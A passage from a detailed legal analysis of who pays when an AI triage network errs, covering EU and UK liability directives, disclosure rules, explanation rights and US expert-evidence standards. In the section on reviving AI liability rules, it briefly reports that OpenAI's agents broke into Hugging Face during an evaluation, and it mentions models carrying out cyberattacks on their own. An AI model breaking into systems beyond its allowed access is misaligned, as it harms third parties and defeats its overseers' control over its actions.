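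Lior also suggests market share liability, which American courts developed for DES, a drug that many companies sold in the same form. Claimants who could not show which company made the pills could recover from each company in proportion to its share of the market. This would seldom help the triage patient, who knows which company built the network. Two networks trained on different data are also much less alike than two DES pills.

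Dickinson agrees that existing law offers enough options, including changing nothing. People who cannot prove that someone wronged them would then recover nothing from the defendant and rely on their own insurance. He accepts that this can be harsh when an AI system's complexity hides a mistake that somebody probably made.

Other scholars want strict liability for that reason. According to Dickinson, David Vladeck would apply it to fully autonomous machines when nobody can assign fault, and Matthew Wansley would apply it to every crash of an automated vehicle, regardless of operator error. Selbst would drop the requirement to prove a reasonable alternative design. Lior is less opposed to strict liability than her title suggests. She notes that tort law often begins with strict liability for a new technology and relaxes it once the benefits and risks are clearer, and she thinks this pattern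 suits AI.

The main objection to strict liability is that even a well-designed system makes some errors that are nobody's fault. Suppose a hospital sees 5,000 urgent patients a year, and nurses miss 3% of them while a network misses 2%. Suppose also that every miss causes the same injury and that one in ten of the nurses' misses is negligent. With nurses, 150 patients are injured and the hospital compensates 15. With the network, 100 are injured, but under strict liability the hospital or the developer compensates all of them. The safer system could cost more, and the hospital might keep the nurses to save money.

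Supporters can reply that the nurses look cheaper only because 135 injured patients bear their own losses. A low error rate is a good reason to use the network, but it doesn't justify making the 100 people it injures bear their losses for everyone else's benefit. The two sides disagree about what liability is for. An expected error is no reason to make anyone pay if the purpose is to correct wrongs, but fault hardly matters if the purpose is to spread the cost of a useful activity.

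Strict liability would also be much easier to apply to cars than to triage. A collision is obvious, and under Wansley's rule it would be enough to establish liability. A triage patient arrives already ill, so even a claimant who didn't have to prove fault or defect would need medical evidence that the mark was wrong and that earlier treatment would have prevented the injury.

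## What have European and British lawmakers put in place of an explanation?

European lawmakers have mostly not imposed strict liability for AI. Claimants must still prove their case, but lawmakers have tried to make this easier through disclosure duties, which require a defendant to hand over evidence, and rebuttable presumptions, which require a court to treat a fact as proved unless the defendant disproves it. Neither provides an explanation of a network's output, but a presumption determines who loses if nobody can explain it.

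In September 2022 the European Commission, which drafts the EU's laws, proposed both tools in a pair of directives. A directive is a law that member states must write into their national law. The Commission withdrew the directive on fault-based claims in 2025. The other, on defective products, became law, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt it.

### Disclosure under the AI Liability Directive

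The withdrawn proposal was the AI Liability Directive. The European Parliament had asked in 2020 for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems. The European Commission acknowledged in its proposal that respondents to a public consultation, apart from larger businesses, also preferred strict liability. But it left the question to a later review because it thought the products that might justify strict liability were not yet widely available. It also rejected a full reversal of the burden of proof, which businesses had opposed.

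Article 3 dealt with evidence about high-risk systems. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, puts emergency triage systems in that category, so the triage patient could have used the article like this:

1. The patient asks the developer or the hospital for the evidence it holds about the network.
2. If it refuses, the patient goes to a court, even before suing, with enough facts to make a claim plausible.
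3. The court orders disclosure of what is necessary and proportionate, and takes steps to protect trade secrets. During a lawsuit, it can also order someone to preserve evidence.
4. If the defendant in a lawsuit disobeys, the court presumes the breach that the evidence was meant to prove.

A developer who defied an order to disclose its training records would therefore have had to prove that its data were good enough. Refusing the patient's first request would not have had this consequence. The duty also covered only evidence that the developer or hospital already had. A developer who had never tried to find out why its network marked young walk-in patients "not urgent" would have had no explanation to hand over, and Article 3 didn't require it to create one.

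### The presumption that fault led to the output

Article 4 was about causation. The Commission's worry was that a claimant might find it excessively difficult to prove that something for which the defendant was responsible had caused a particular output. The court would therefore have presumed the link between the defendant's fault and the output if three conditions held:

- The defendant had breached a duty of care directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred. The claimant had to prove this, unless the court already presumed it under Article 3.
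- It was reasonably likely, in the circumstances, that the fault had influenced the output.
- The claimant had proved that the output gave rise to the damage.

The second condition was much easier to meet than the but-for test. Failing to file documents with an authority would not have met it, but the Commission thought that letting a system operate outside its proper limits could, if the damage happened outside those limits. In the triage case, the network made a mistake about the kind of patient the developer had left out, so a court would hardly need an expert to find some influence reasonably likely. A feature attribution showing that the mark depended on age and manner of arrival might have removed any doubt, even though it couldn't prove but-for causation.

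The developer could still have rebutted the presumption. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that an expert trains 100 networks on better data and only 40 mark the patient urgent. The omission made a wrong mark more likely, so the presumption would probably have applied. The developer would then have pointed to the other 60 networks as evidence that better data would have made no difference. The proposal left the standard of proof to national law. A court that decides on the balance of probabilities might have accepted this rebuttal. A court that demands near certainty might have rejected it, and the patient would then have won on evidence that fails the ordinary but-for test.

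Further rules applied to particular defendants and systems:

| Claim | Extra rule |
|---|---|
| Against the developer of a high-risk system | The claimant had to prove the breach of one of five AI Act duties, on data, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security, or corrective action |
| Against the deployer of a high-risk system | It was enough that the deployer had ignored the instructions for use or fed in irrelevant data |
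| About any high-risk system | No presumption if the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably get enough evidence and expertise to prove the link |
| About any other AI system | No presumption unless the court found the link excessively difficult to prove |
| Against a private person | No presumption unless that person had materially interfered with how the system operated, or had failed to set its operating conditions when required and able to |

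Under the recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles), courts were not to require claimants to explain the characteristics of a system outside the high-risk category, or how those characteristics made causation harder to prove. Otherwise, claimants would have had to explain the network to show that nobody could explain it.

The rule about high-risk systems gave developers a reason to be open, because one who handed over a working copy, the training data and good records could argue that the patient no longer needed a presumption. But an expert would still have had to experiment on that material, and whether such expertise was "reasonably accessible" would presumably have depended on what the experiment cost.

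### What the claimant still had to prove

The presumption covered one link in the causal chain. The patient still had to prove fault and show that an urgent mark would have led to treatment in time. Article 4 would not have helped the widow in *Barnett*, because her husband would have died even with prompt treatment.

The presumption also fitted some of the listed faults badly. If the developer breached the transparency duty by giving nurses no usable information about how the network reached its marks, that fault would not normally influence the mark. It would influence what a nurse did after seeing the mark, and Article 4 contained no presumption about that.

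Recital 15 was a larger problem for the triage patient. In it, the Commission said the directive did not need to cover damage caused by a human assessment and decision when the AI system had only provided information or advice. The patient's claim was covered if the software put patients in order by itself, but probably not if a nurse read "not urgent", looked at the patient and agreed.

The Commission reasoned that in such a case the damage can be traced to a person's act, so AI makes causation no harder to prove. That reasoning holds for a claim against the nurse. But a patient who sues the developer still has to connect the missing data to the mark, and the nurse's involvement doesn't make that easier.

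### The debate and the withdrawal

In support of the proposal, the Commission argued that people injured where AI was involved should be as well protected as other injured people. It also expected clearer rules to help business, and estimated that they would add about €500 million to €1.1 billion to the EU's AI market in 2025.

According to the Parliament's research service, EPRS (2023), some stakeholders and academics questioned whether the proposed regime would be effective, whether it fitted with the AI Act, and whether it would hold back innovation. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker called the 2022 proposals "half-hearted" because they relied on disclosure and a set of narrow presumptions. His criticism seems fair for Article 4, since a patient could meet every other condition and still lose by failing to prove that a developer had breached a technical duty under the AI Act.

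In September 2024 the research service published a study of alternatives. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a history of the proposal, the study proposed extending the rules to general-purpose and other "high-impact" systems and to software as a whole. It discussed a mixture of fault-based and strict liability. It also recommended a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, so that 27 countries would not each write their own version. Extending the rules to all software would have spared courts many arguments about whether a program counts as AI, but it would also have made the law much broader at a time when governments could not agree on the narrower proposal.

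The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. In May the Parliament's Internal Market Committee called a directive "premature and unnecessary" at that stage and asked the committee in charge to reject the proposal. The Commission formally withdrew it on 6 October 2025. It had concluded that governments were unlikely to agree, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, but it left open other approaches.

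A patient who sues a hospital for negligence in an EU country therefore relies on national rules of proof, some of which already include presumptions or strict liability. The proposal would have set a minimum standard and let countries keep rules that were better for claimants.

### Software as a product

The surviving law, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), replaces the Product Liability Directive of 1985 for products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The 1985 rules still govern older products, so for some years when a hospital got its network may matter more than anything an expert can find by examining it.

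The new directive lists software as a product, except free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including a product's ability to keep learning after sale. If a product's very purpose is to prevent damage, they must also consider its failure to do so. A triage network arguably has that purpose, since hospitals use it to get urgent patients to a doctor in time.

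These rules set no error rate above which a network is defective. Mindy Duffourc of Maastricht University argues, in an abstract reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026), that AI products are hard to judge by the usual tests of defect because they show "behavior" instead of the static conditions of ordinary products. Fault-based law has standards for how people and companies behave, but product liability has none for how products behave. A cracked bottle is defective whoever opens it, but the triage network is right about most patients and wrong about a particular group, so a court has to decide whether that is a defect or an acceptable error rate.

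The directive is also limited in who can claim and for what:

- Only natural persons can claim, although an insurer or an heir can take over a person's claim.
- It covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm.
- It covers damage to property, but not to the defective product itself or to property used only for professional purposes.
- It covers the destruction or corruption of data that are not used professionally.

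Someone who is refused a job or a loan because of a biased network has no claim under this list, unless the refusal also caused a medically recognised illness. The AI Liability Directive could have helped them, because it would have covered fundamental rights and any other interest that national law protects.

The defendants are mainly manufacturers, including component makers. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, importers and some others can also be defendants. A hospital that only uses a network it bought isn't among them. A hospital counts as a manufacturer if it builds a network for its own use, and may count as one if it substantially modifies a bought network and puts it back into service. If the developer and a contractor are both liable, the patient can recover the whole loss from either. Somebody else's carelessness, such as a nurse's failure to check the mark, doesn't reduce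 what the developer owes the patient.

### Disclosure and presumptions in product cases

Under Article 9, a claimant who has sued and shown that the claim is plausible has a right to the defendant's relevant evidence. Unlike the withdrawn proposal, this right isn't limited to high-risk AI. Defendants can request evidence too, so the developer can ask for the patient's medical records if it needs them for its defence.

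One paragraph of the article comes fairly close to a duty to explain. It lets a court require a party to present its evidence in an "easily accessible and easily understandable manner" if the cost and effort are proportionate. A recital adds that the evidence can include new documents made by compiling or classifying what the defendant already has. A court might therefore order the triage developer to count its records of young walk-in patients and produce a readable table, which would show a zero. The article is much harder to read as allowing an order to retrain the network, because retraining would create evidence the developer doesn't already have.

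Article 10 leaves the claimant to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but then adds several presumptions. A court presumes a defect in any of these cases:

- The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule that was meant to protect against the risk of this damage.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or reasonably foreseeable use.

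A wrong mark from a network that is running normally is probably not an obvious malfunction, so the triage patient would have to rely on one of the other grounds for presuming a defect or prove the defect directly. Direct proof would not be hard with a working copy of the network, because an expert could run the records of other young walk-in patients through it.

Once a defect is established, the court presumes the causal link if the damage is of a kind "typically consistent" with it. Harm from late treatment is typical of a network that underrates urgent patients, so this presumption would cover the link that Article 4 of the withdrawn proposal left the patient to prove. The developer could rebut it by proving that every doctor was busy or, on facts like *Barnett*, that treatment would have come too late.

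### Circumstantial proof and excessive difficulty

Under the 1985 directive, courts could already infer causation from circumstantial evidence. In *W and Others v Sanofi Pasteur* (2017), a man developed multiple sclerosis soon after vaccination against hepatitis B. Medical research had neither established nor ruled out a link. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that a national court could still infer a defect and a causal link from serious, specific and consistent evidence, such as the short time between vaccination and illness and the lack of family history of the disease. But national law could not treat a fixed set of such facts as automatic proof, because the burden of proof had to stay with the claimant.

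In an earlier case about pacemakers, *Boston Scientific* (2015), the same court held that if products in a series have a potential defect, a court may treat each one as defective without proof that it has the fault. The reasoning suits software well, because copies of a network are identical, whereas pacemakers in a series differ slightly. A network's errors at a hospital in Lyon can show that a copy in Munich is defective, but not that the defect injured the patient in Munich.

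*Sanofi* allowed national courts to draw such inferences but didn't require them to. Article 10(4) of the new directive requires a court to presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but, despite disclosure, faces excessive difficulties in proving them, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity.

Recital 48 covers what counts as excessive difficulty. It gives machine learning as an example of complex technology. As an example of a complex causal link, it gives one that the claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. The claimant should argue that the difficulty exists but need not prove it. As in the withdrawn proposal, the claimant need not explain the AI system's specific characteristics or how they make the causal link harder to establish. The defendant may dispute that the difficulty exists.

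A claimant may be excused from explaining the network but must still produce evidence to meet the "likely" standard, such as a pattern of similar errors, a test on altered records or even an attribution. Helping to meet that standard may be the best use in European law for explanations that are informative but not reliable enough to prove a defect by themselves.

How much Article 10(4) helps a claimant depends on the country. According to the recital, national law often requires a high degree of probability. Suppose a court normally requires a probability of 90%, and the evidence makes it 56% probable that the defect caused the patient's injury. The patient would ordinarily lose, but could now win if the court accepts 56% as "likely" and the developer doesn't rebut the presumption. In Ireland, where civil courts decide on the balance of probabilities, 56% is already enough. The presumption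 adds little there unless "likely" can mean a probability of 50% or less, and the directive doesn't define the word.

Better explanation methods could also make the presumption harder to get. If a developer discloses a working copy and an expert can test it in an afternoon, a court may decide that the difficulties are no longer excessive. That would be reasonable if the expert can answer the legal question from the test, but a mistake if the developer supplied only a table of SHAP values, which could look like an explanation without helping the patient prove the case.

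### The triage patient under both directives

The two directives treat the same chain of events very differently. For a claim against the developer, with a high-risk network that sorts the queue by itself:

| What is at issue | AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) | New Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the developer was careless with its data | The patient proves it, or the court presumes it if the developer disobeys a disclosure order | Irrelevant |
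| Whether the carelessness led to the mark | The court presumes it if some influence was reasonably likely | Irrelevant |
| Whether the network was defective | Irrelevant | The patient proves it, or the court presumes it |
| Whether the mark led to the injury | The patient proves it | The court presumes it if the injury is typical of the defect, or if the link is likely and too difficult to prove |

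The second row means that a patient who relies on the new directive doesn't have to show what a network trained on better data would have done, which is the hardest experiment in this field. If the developer replies that the network would have learned the same rule from better data, it has shown only that the defect would still have been there.

In the earlier negligence calculation, eight of ten retrained networks marked the patient urgent, and the claim failed at 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.448. In a product claim, the comparison is instead with a network that doesn't have the defect. If that network would certainly have marked this patient urgent, the first factor is 1 and the result is 0.56, so the patient could win without a presumption.

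The developer has a defence if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states can remove this defence for some products. An opaque network does not automatically qualify, because the test is objective and asks whether the defect could be discovered, not whether it could be explained. A trial run on a few young walk-in patients would have revealed the error without any understanding of the weights.

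### The attempt to bring AI liability rules back

Politicians still disagree about the Commission's withdrawal of the AI liability directive. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports an October 2026 debate in the European Parliament that split the parties behind the Commission's president. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to bring the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that when a phone charger explodes, people call it "cheap, dangerous junk" and hold the manufacturer liable. She wanted a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI.

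Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. She thought the Greens and Socialists were living on a "completely different planet" from everyone else.

Van Sparrentak's example is weaker than it sounds, because the new directive treats AI software much like the charger. Her point about testing is stronger, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, and Hugging Face, as a company, can't claim under the directive. Stanciuc notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

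Kokalari's reply doesn't answer the argument about compensation. As the European Commission wrote in 2022, safety requirements of this kind don't provide relief to people who are harmed. The AI Act can still help an injured person indirectly, because breaking a mandatory safety rule can lead a court to presume a defect. But the rule must be in force, and Kokalari led the Parliament's work on a package that weakened the Act and delayed a core part of it.

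### The Law Commission's proposals

The new directive doesn't apply in Great Britain. In England and Wales, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers strictly liable but has no presumptions comparable to the directive's. Northern Ireland is due to adopt the directive by 9 December 2026, as CMS's *Product Liability reform* explains, so patients there may soon have presumptions that patients in England and Wales lack.

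On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission published provisional proposals to change this. The Law Commission's *Product liability* notes that few cases under the 1987 Act have led to reported judgments, and that those few suggest it can be hard to prove a defect or its link to the harm, especially when the technology is complex. It proposes to:

- treat software and AI systems as products, including those supplied by download;
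- make the test of defect clearer and more structured;
- compensate people for the loss of data and for damage to property with both private and professional uses;
- create a rebuttable presumption of defect and a "risk-sharing mechanism" for cases with exceptional evidential difficulties.

The presumption looks narrower than the European ones because it covers only the defect, not the causal link, and "exceptional" seems to set a higher threshold than "excessive". It would be of limited use to the triage patient, because an expert with a working copy of the network could prove the defect fairly easily. It would be harder to prove that a correct mark would have prevented the injury.

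Risk sharing might help with that, depending on what the final scheme covers. If it let courts award damages in proportion to the probability of causation, a patient with a £1 million loss and a 44.8% probability would receive £448,000 instead of nothing. If the same rule applied above 50%, a patient with a 56% probability would receive £560,000 instead of the full £1 million. The House of Lords divided liability in a similar way in *Barker*.

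Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights complained in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026) that powerful developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. It wants the government to address this problem, and says responsibility should sit with whoever is best able to prevent harm. Product liability rules are only a partial solution. The EU directive, for example, stops a developer from using a contract to escape liability to the patient, but it doesn't generally stop the developer from making the hospital promise to reimburse it.

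Parliament has already gone further for self-driving cars, by sparing the injured person from having to prove fault or a defect. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of an automated vehicle must pay for an accident that the vehicle causes while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. Only the insurer might need an explanation of the network, and it can better afford the experts than the injured person can.

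The Law Commission's consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the Commission expects to publish final recommendations late that year. Until Parliament acts on them, a claimant in England who can't prove what happened inside a triage network has to rely on the ordinary rules of evidence, including the *Keefe* principle if the developer failed to keep proper records.

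## Can a claimant obtain an explanation, and will a court rely on it?

Most experiments that could help the triage patient need something the developer or the hospital holds, such as a working copy of the network, the training data or the logs. The patient has a medical record and perhaps a printout of the mark. Before trial, in a process called discovery, American courts let each side demand relevant evidence from the other if the burden of producing it is proportionate.

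Route Fifty's *When self-driving cars crash, who's responsible?* (2022) notes that courts already have procedures for balancing commercial secrets against disclosure, and suggests that opaque networks may be the greater challenge. But many claimants can't get access to the system at all, so its opacity never becomes an issue in their cases.

### The circular demand

*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) examines disputes over access to AI and older automated systems. Companies that resisted disclosure usually argued that the other side had not shown why it needed the evidence, or that secrecy, privacy or cost protected the evidence anyway. Together, these arguments create a Catch-22 in which the company need not reveal what is inside the system until the claimant justifies the request, which the claimant can't do without knowing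 what is inside.

Suppose the triage patient suspects that the training data contained no young walk-in patients, and asks for the data. The developer replies that the suspicion is speculation, which is true, but only because the patient hasn't seen the data.

Cen and colleagues list seven things that companies have and their opponents usually lack: the model, the data, internal documents, logs from the system's use, expertise, computing power and infrastructure (the software tools for running and analysing the system). People tend to overlook the last three. A patient who can't pay anyone to run the network gains little from a working copy of it. In *Legally-Informed Explainable AI*, Mansi, Karusala and Riedl (2025) cite research in which even public defenders who had performance evaluations of forensic software struggled to challenge it, partly because they didn't understand how such software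 is developed.

One kind of access can often replace another. For example, if the developer won't hand over the weights, an expert may learn enough by sending the network thousands of test records and examining the marks it returns.

### DNA software and a sentencing score

The clearest figures come from criminal cases about TrueAllele, a program that calculates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a particular person. Defendants wanted the source code so their experts could look for mistakes. Cen and colleagues found 24 proceedings in which the parties disputed access to the code, and courts refused to order disclosure in 21 of them.

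In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California appeal court overturned an order to disclose TrueAllele's code. A declaration for the defence had shown a good understanding of how the program worked, and patents and published articles described its method. The court thought this weakened the claim that the defence needed the code. On that reasoning, the knowledge a defendant needs to justify a request for code also counts against the request. The court also relied on validation studies and on testimony from the program's developer, who had a financial interest in it.

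A New Jersey appeal court reached the opposite result in *State v. Pickett* (2021) and ordered disclosure under a protective order, which limits who may see the code and what they may do with it. The court noted that the company or law enforcement had carried out 35 of the 36 validation studies. The defence could also point to FST, another DNA program based on the same method. An audit of FST's code had found that the program left out some of the genetic data, which exaggerated the likelihood of guilt. The documentation did not reveal this omission, and the defence knew about it only because a federal judge had ordered disclosure of FST's code in an earlier case.

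*Pickett* is the more convincing decision, because a description of a method can't show whether a program carries it out correctly. But a claimant in a case about a neural network should ask for something other than the source code, which mostly sets out how to train and run the network. The rule the network learned is in its weights, so a patient who won access only to the code might learn very little about the mark.

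*State v. Loomis* (2016) concerned COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Eric Loomis argued that using the score at his sentencing violated his right to be sentenced on accurate information, because the program's method was secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court disagreed because he could check the program's inputs and dispute its score, and because studies had found the program reasonably accurate. But the court required future reports to carry warnings, including that nobody had validated the program on Wisconsin's population.

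Cen and colleagues object that one person's inputs and score can't show whether the score came from facts about that person, from patterns in a wider group, or from a mismatch between that group and the local population. In the triage example, two yes-or-no inputs allow 16 possible rules, and eight of them would mark this patient "not urgent". A patient who sees only their own record and mark can't tell which of the eight the network uses.

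### What civil claimants have obtained

Claimants in civil cases have had mixed results, as Cen and colleagues' survey of the cases shows:

| Case | What the claimants obtained | What they did not obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Houston teachers, over performance scores used in dismissals | Part of the source code, for their expert only | Enough to reproduce a teacher's score |
| *K.W. v. Armstrong*, over a tool that set care budgets in Idaho | The method, its weights, the training data and each person's inputs and outputs | Tests for accuracy or bias, because the state had never done any |
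| *Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, over a tool allegedly used to refuse care | Documents about the tool's design, purpose and use | Source code, data and rules |
| *Mobley v. Workday*, over software that screens job applicants | An agreement to hand over training data for one model | Evaluation data, which Workday said did not exist |

In the Houston case, the judge left the trade secrets protected and said that the proper remedy was to overturn the policy of using secret scores. The school district later agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores that nobody could verify. That remedy works against a public body that must follow a fair procedure, but it would not compensate an injured patient.

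The Idaho result would be the most useful in a negligence claim. If the triage developer has to admit it never tested the network for accuracy, the patient has strong evidence of breach even without an explanation of the weights.

Privacy creates another obstacle, because the expert needs other patients' records to retrain a triage network. Courts can sometimes deal with this by having names removed. In the *New York Times* copyright suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, the court ordered OpenAI in December 2025 to produce 20 million anonymised ChatGPT logs. Access can also be fragile. In the same case, OpenAI let the newspapers search its training data only on machines it provided. After they had spent more than 150 hours searching, the results on one machine were lost, and each side blamed the other.

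### A three-part test

Cen and colleagues propose a test for judges who have to decide such disputes:

1. Compare what each side has under the seven headings. Stop if the claimant can already prove the claim, or couldn't prove it even with everything the company has.
2. Work out the benefit of the requested access divided by its risk to the company. Compare this with the same ratio for the minimum access needed to reproduce the elements of the claim. The request passes if its ratio is at least as high.
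3. Let the company propose a safer alternative, such as supervised testing, if it would serve the claimant's purpose equally well without lowering the ratio.

The benefit is roughly what the claimant would have to spend to get equivalent information elsewhere. The risk is what the company might lose, multiplied by the chance of losing it. Suppose the patient's minimum is the right to run test records through the network, with a benefit of $100,000 and a risk of $10,000, for a ratio of 10. The patient also asks for the training data, which would cost $900,000 to collect independently. Disclosing it carries a 3% chance of leaking a secret worth $2 million, so the risk is $60,000. The ratio is 15, which is above 10, so the request passes. If the chance of a leak were 6%, the ratio would be 7.5 and the request would fail.

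This gives judges a clear structure, but under the second step, making the test records safer to run can, oddly, defeat a request for the training data. If the developer cuts the risk of running the test records to $1,000, the minimum ratio rises to 100. The request for the training data then fails even at a 3% chance of a leak, although nothing about the data has changed. The first step also brings back part of the circular problem, since the judge must predict whether evidence that nobody outside the company has seen would be enough to prove the claim.

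The outcome of this test depends heavily on the choice of claim. The patient may need only a working copy to prove a defect. In negligence, the minimum arguably includes the training data, because the expert needs it for retraining. If a judge accepted that, the request would automatically pass the second step.

### Rights to an explanation in Europe

In the European Union, people affected by automated decisions have rights to an explanation that don't depend on a lawsuit. These rights are separate from the disclosure a court can order in a product liability claim.

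The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice interpreted those words in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data, in a concise and intelligible form. A complicated formula would not be enough. The court suggested that telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough.

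That is close to a counterfactual explanation. The triage hospital might comply by telling the patient that the network would have marked them urgent if they had been 40 or over and had not walked in.

The court also held that a company relying on a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the secret against the person's right to know. National law can't automatically exclude access whenever a trade secret is involved. This avoids part of the American Catch-22, because an independent body sees the information before deciding whether the person should have it.

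The right covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. It might not cover the triage case if a nurse genuinely reviewed the mark. In *SCHUFA* (2023), however, the same court treated a credit score as an automated decision where a lender drew strongly on it, so the right might still apply if the nurse merely passed on the mark.

Under Article 86 of the AI Act, a person can ask a deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The deployer must have based the decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, such as those used for emergency triage, but the decision doesn't have to be fully automated. It must also significantly affect the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU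 law doesn't already provide it.

Both rights are designed to help a person understand and challenge a decision, not to prove liability, so the explanation concerns that person's data and that decision. Under Article 86, the hospital owes the explanation, but it may never have seen the training data. A lawful answer could leave out how the developer tested the network, what a better network would have done and whether earlier treatment would have helped.

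The answer could still help the patient at the start of a case. If the hospital admits that the mark depended only on the patient's age and how they arrived, the patient has a plausible reason to ask a court for more information.

Grozdanovski, in *The Explanations One Needs for the Explanations One Gives*, argues that the EU's two liability proposals of 2022 had the wrong focus because their disclosure rules mostly helped litigants find out whether a company had complied with standards such as those in the AI Act. Grozdanovski thinks a fair trial also requires explanations of the harmful output itself, because otherwise the parties can't properly argue about what caused the harm. This is persuasive for a person who has to answer an accusation based on an output, but less so for the triage patient, who can often prove breach from compliance records and can show a defect by testing the network.

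### Would a judge admit a Shapley analysis?

Even if the patient obtains evidence, the judge may keep it from the jury. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party calling an expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury and rests on sufficient facts, and the expert used reliable methods and applied them reliably to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), a case about whether a drug for morning sickness caused birth defects, the US Supreme Court listed factors for assessing whether a method is reliable. Judges apply these factors flexibly, and a method need not satisfy all of them.

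Suppose the patient's expert has used SHAP, with an older patient who arrived by ambulance as the baseline, and wants to testify that age and manner of arrival each account for half the mark.

- Can others test the method, and have they? Anyone with the network can repeat the calculation and should get the same numbers. What the numbers say about causes is harder to test, and SHAP did badly in Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments.
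- Have other experts reviewed it? SHAP passes easily, since there is a large published literature. But that literature includes the proofs and experiments that the developer's lawyer will read out in cross-examination.
- What is its error rate? For the calculation, an expert can answer precisely. If a program estimated the share for walking in from 1,000 random orders, it would usually land within about 0.03 of the true value of 1/2. Nobody can give an error rate for the claim that half of the mark was "due to" age, because there is no agreed correct answer to compare it with.
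- Do standards control its use? This is SHAP's weakest point. No standard tells the expert which baseline to choose, and other defensible baselines give each fact a share of 1/8 or give age no share at all.
- Do experts generally accept it? Data scientists use SHAP widely to explore models and find bugs. That is not the same as accepting it as proof of why a network reached one decision, which many researchers dispute.

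The Supreme Court also required testimony to fit the question in dispute. The SHAP shares would fit a dispute about whether the network used age, but not the claim that missing training data caused the mark, however carefully the expert calculated them.

A judge could therefore reasonably let the expert explain that they tested age and manner of arrival because SHAP had highlighted both. The judge should be much more reluctant to let the expert tell a jury that age was 50% responsible. Jurors have to divide fault into percentages, and they could mistake a SHAP share for a share of fault.

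Running the network on altered records does better on nearly every factor. The other side can repeat each run, the results need no baseline, and there is no sampling error if the network always gives the same output for the same input. The expert still has to justify the choice of records. A judge might also admit evidence with obvious weaknesses and leave the other side to challenge it, as Judge Bloom did with the prediction about driver suspensions in *Benavides*.

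Some American states still use the older *Frye* test, which depends mainly on general acceptance. English judges decide nearly all injury claims without a jury, so they worry less about excluding weak science. They can restrict expert evidence to what the case reasonably requires, and they usually give weak evidence less weight.

### The stalled rule on AI evidence

Rule 702 applies when an expert relies on AI, but it doesn't clearly apply when a non-expert presents an AI system's output. For example, a hospital clerk might ask a language model why the triage network marked the patient "not urgent" and read the answer to the jury.

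The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. The rule would have applied the standards of Rule 702 to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert. The public could comment from August 2025 to February 2026, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The committee's *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) records two hearings and more than 70 written comments.

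The committee decided in May 2026 not to move ahead for now. Its chair, Judge Jesse Furman, set out the reasons and a new draft in his report (Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. Some saw no problem yet, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said that prosecutors and other parties were already presenting AI output without experts. The new draft covers only artificial intelligence and requires advance notice to the other side. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though a court could accept other proof in exceptional cases.

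Under the draft's explanatory note, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually find that its reliability has not been proved. But an expert may overcome this by explaining how developers trained the system and showing, for instance through validation studies, that its error rate is low. Judges would also consider whether anyone independent had evaluated the system and whether the training data represented the people involved in the case, a point on which the triage developer would fail.

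The rule would not keep the triage mark out of court, because the patient offers it only to prove what the nurse saw, not that the case was not urgent. The rule would matter for the clerk's testimony, because the clerk would be offering the language model's answer as a correct explanation of the network.

The legal scholar Jeffrey Bellin would solve the problem by extending the rule against hearsay to statements by AI, according to his abstract, which is reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). That rule generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them in order to prove that it is true. Courts would keep out some AI statements and admit others, as they already do with statements by people. Furman's committee thought the hearsay rule a poor match because its remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI system. In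 the clerk's case, the jury would probably not hear the model's answer under either approach unless somebody gave the court a good reason to trust it.

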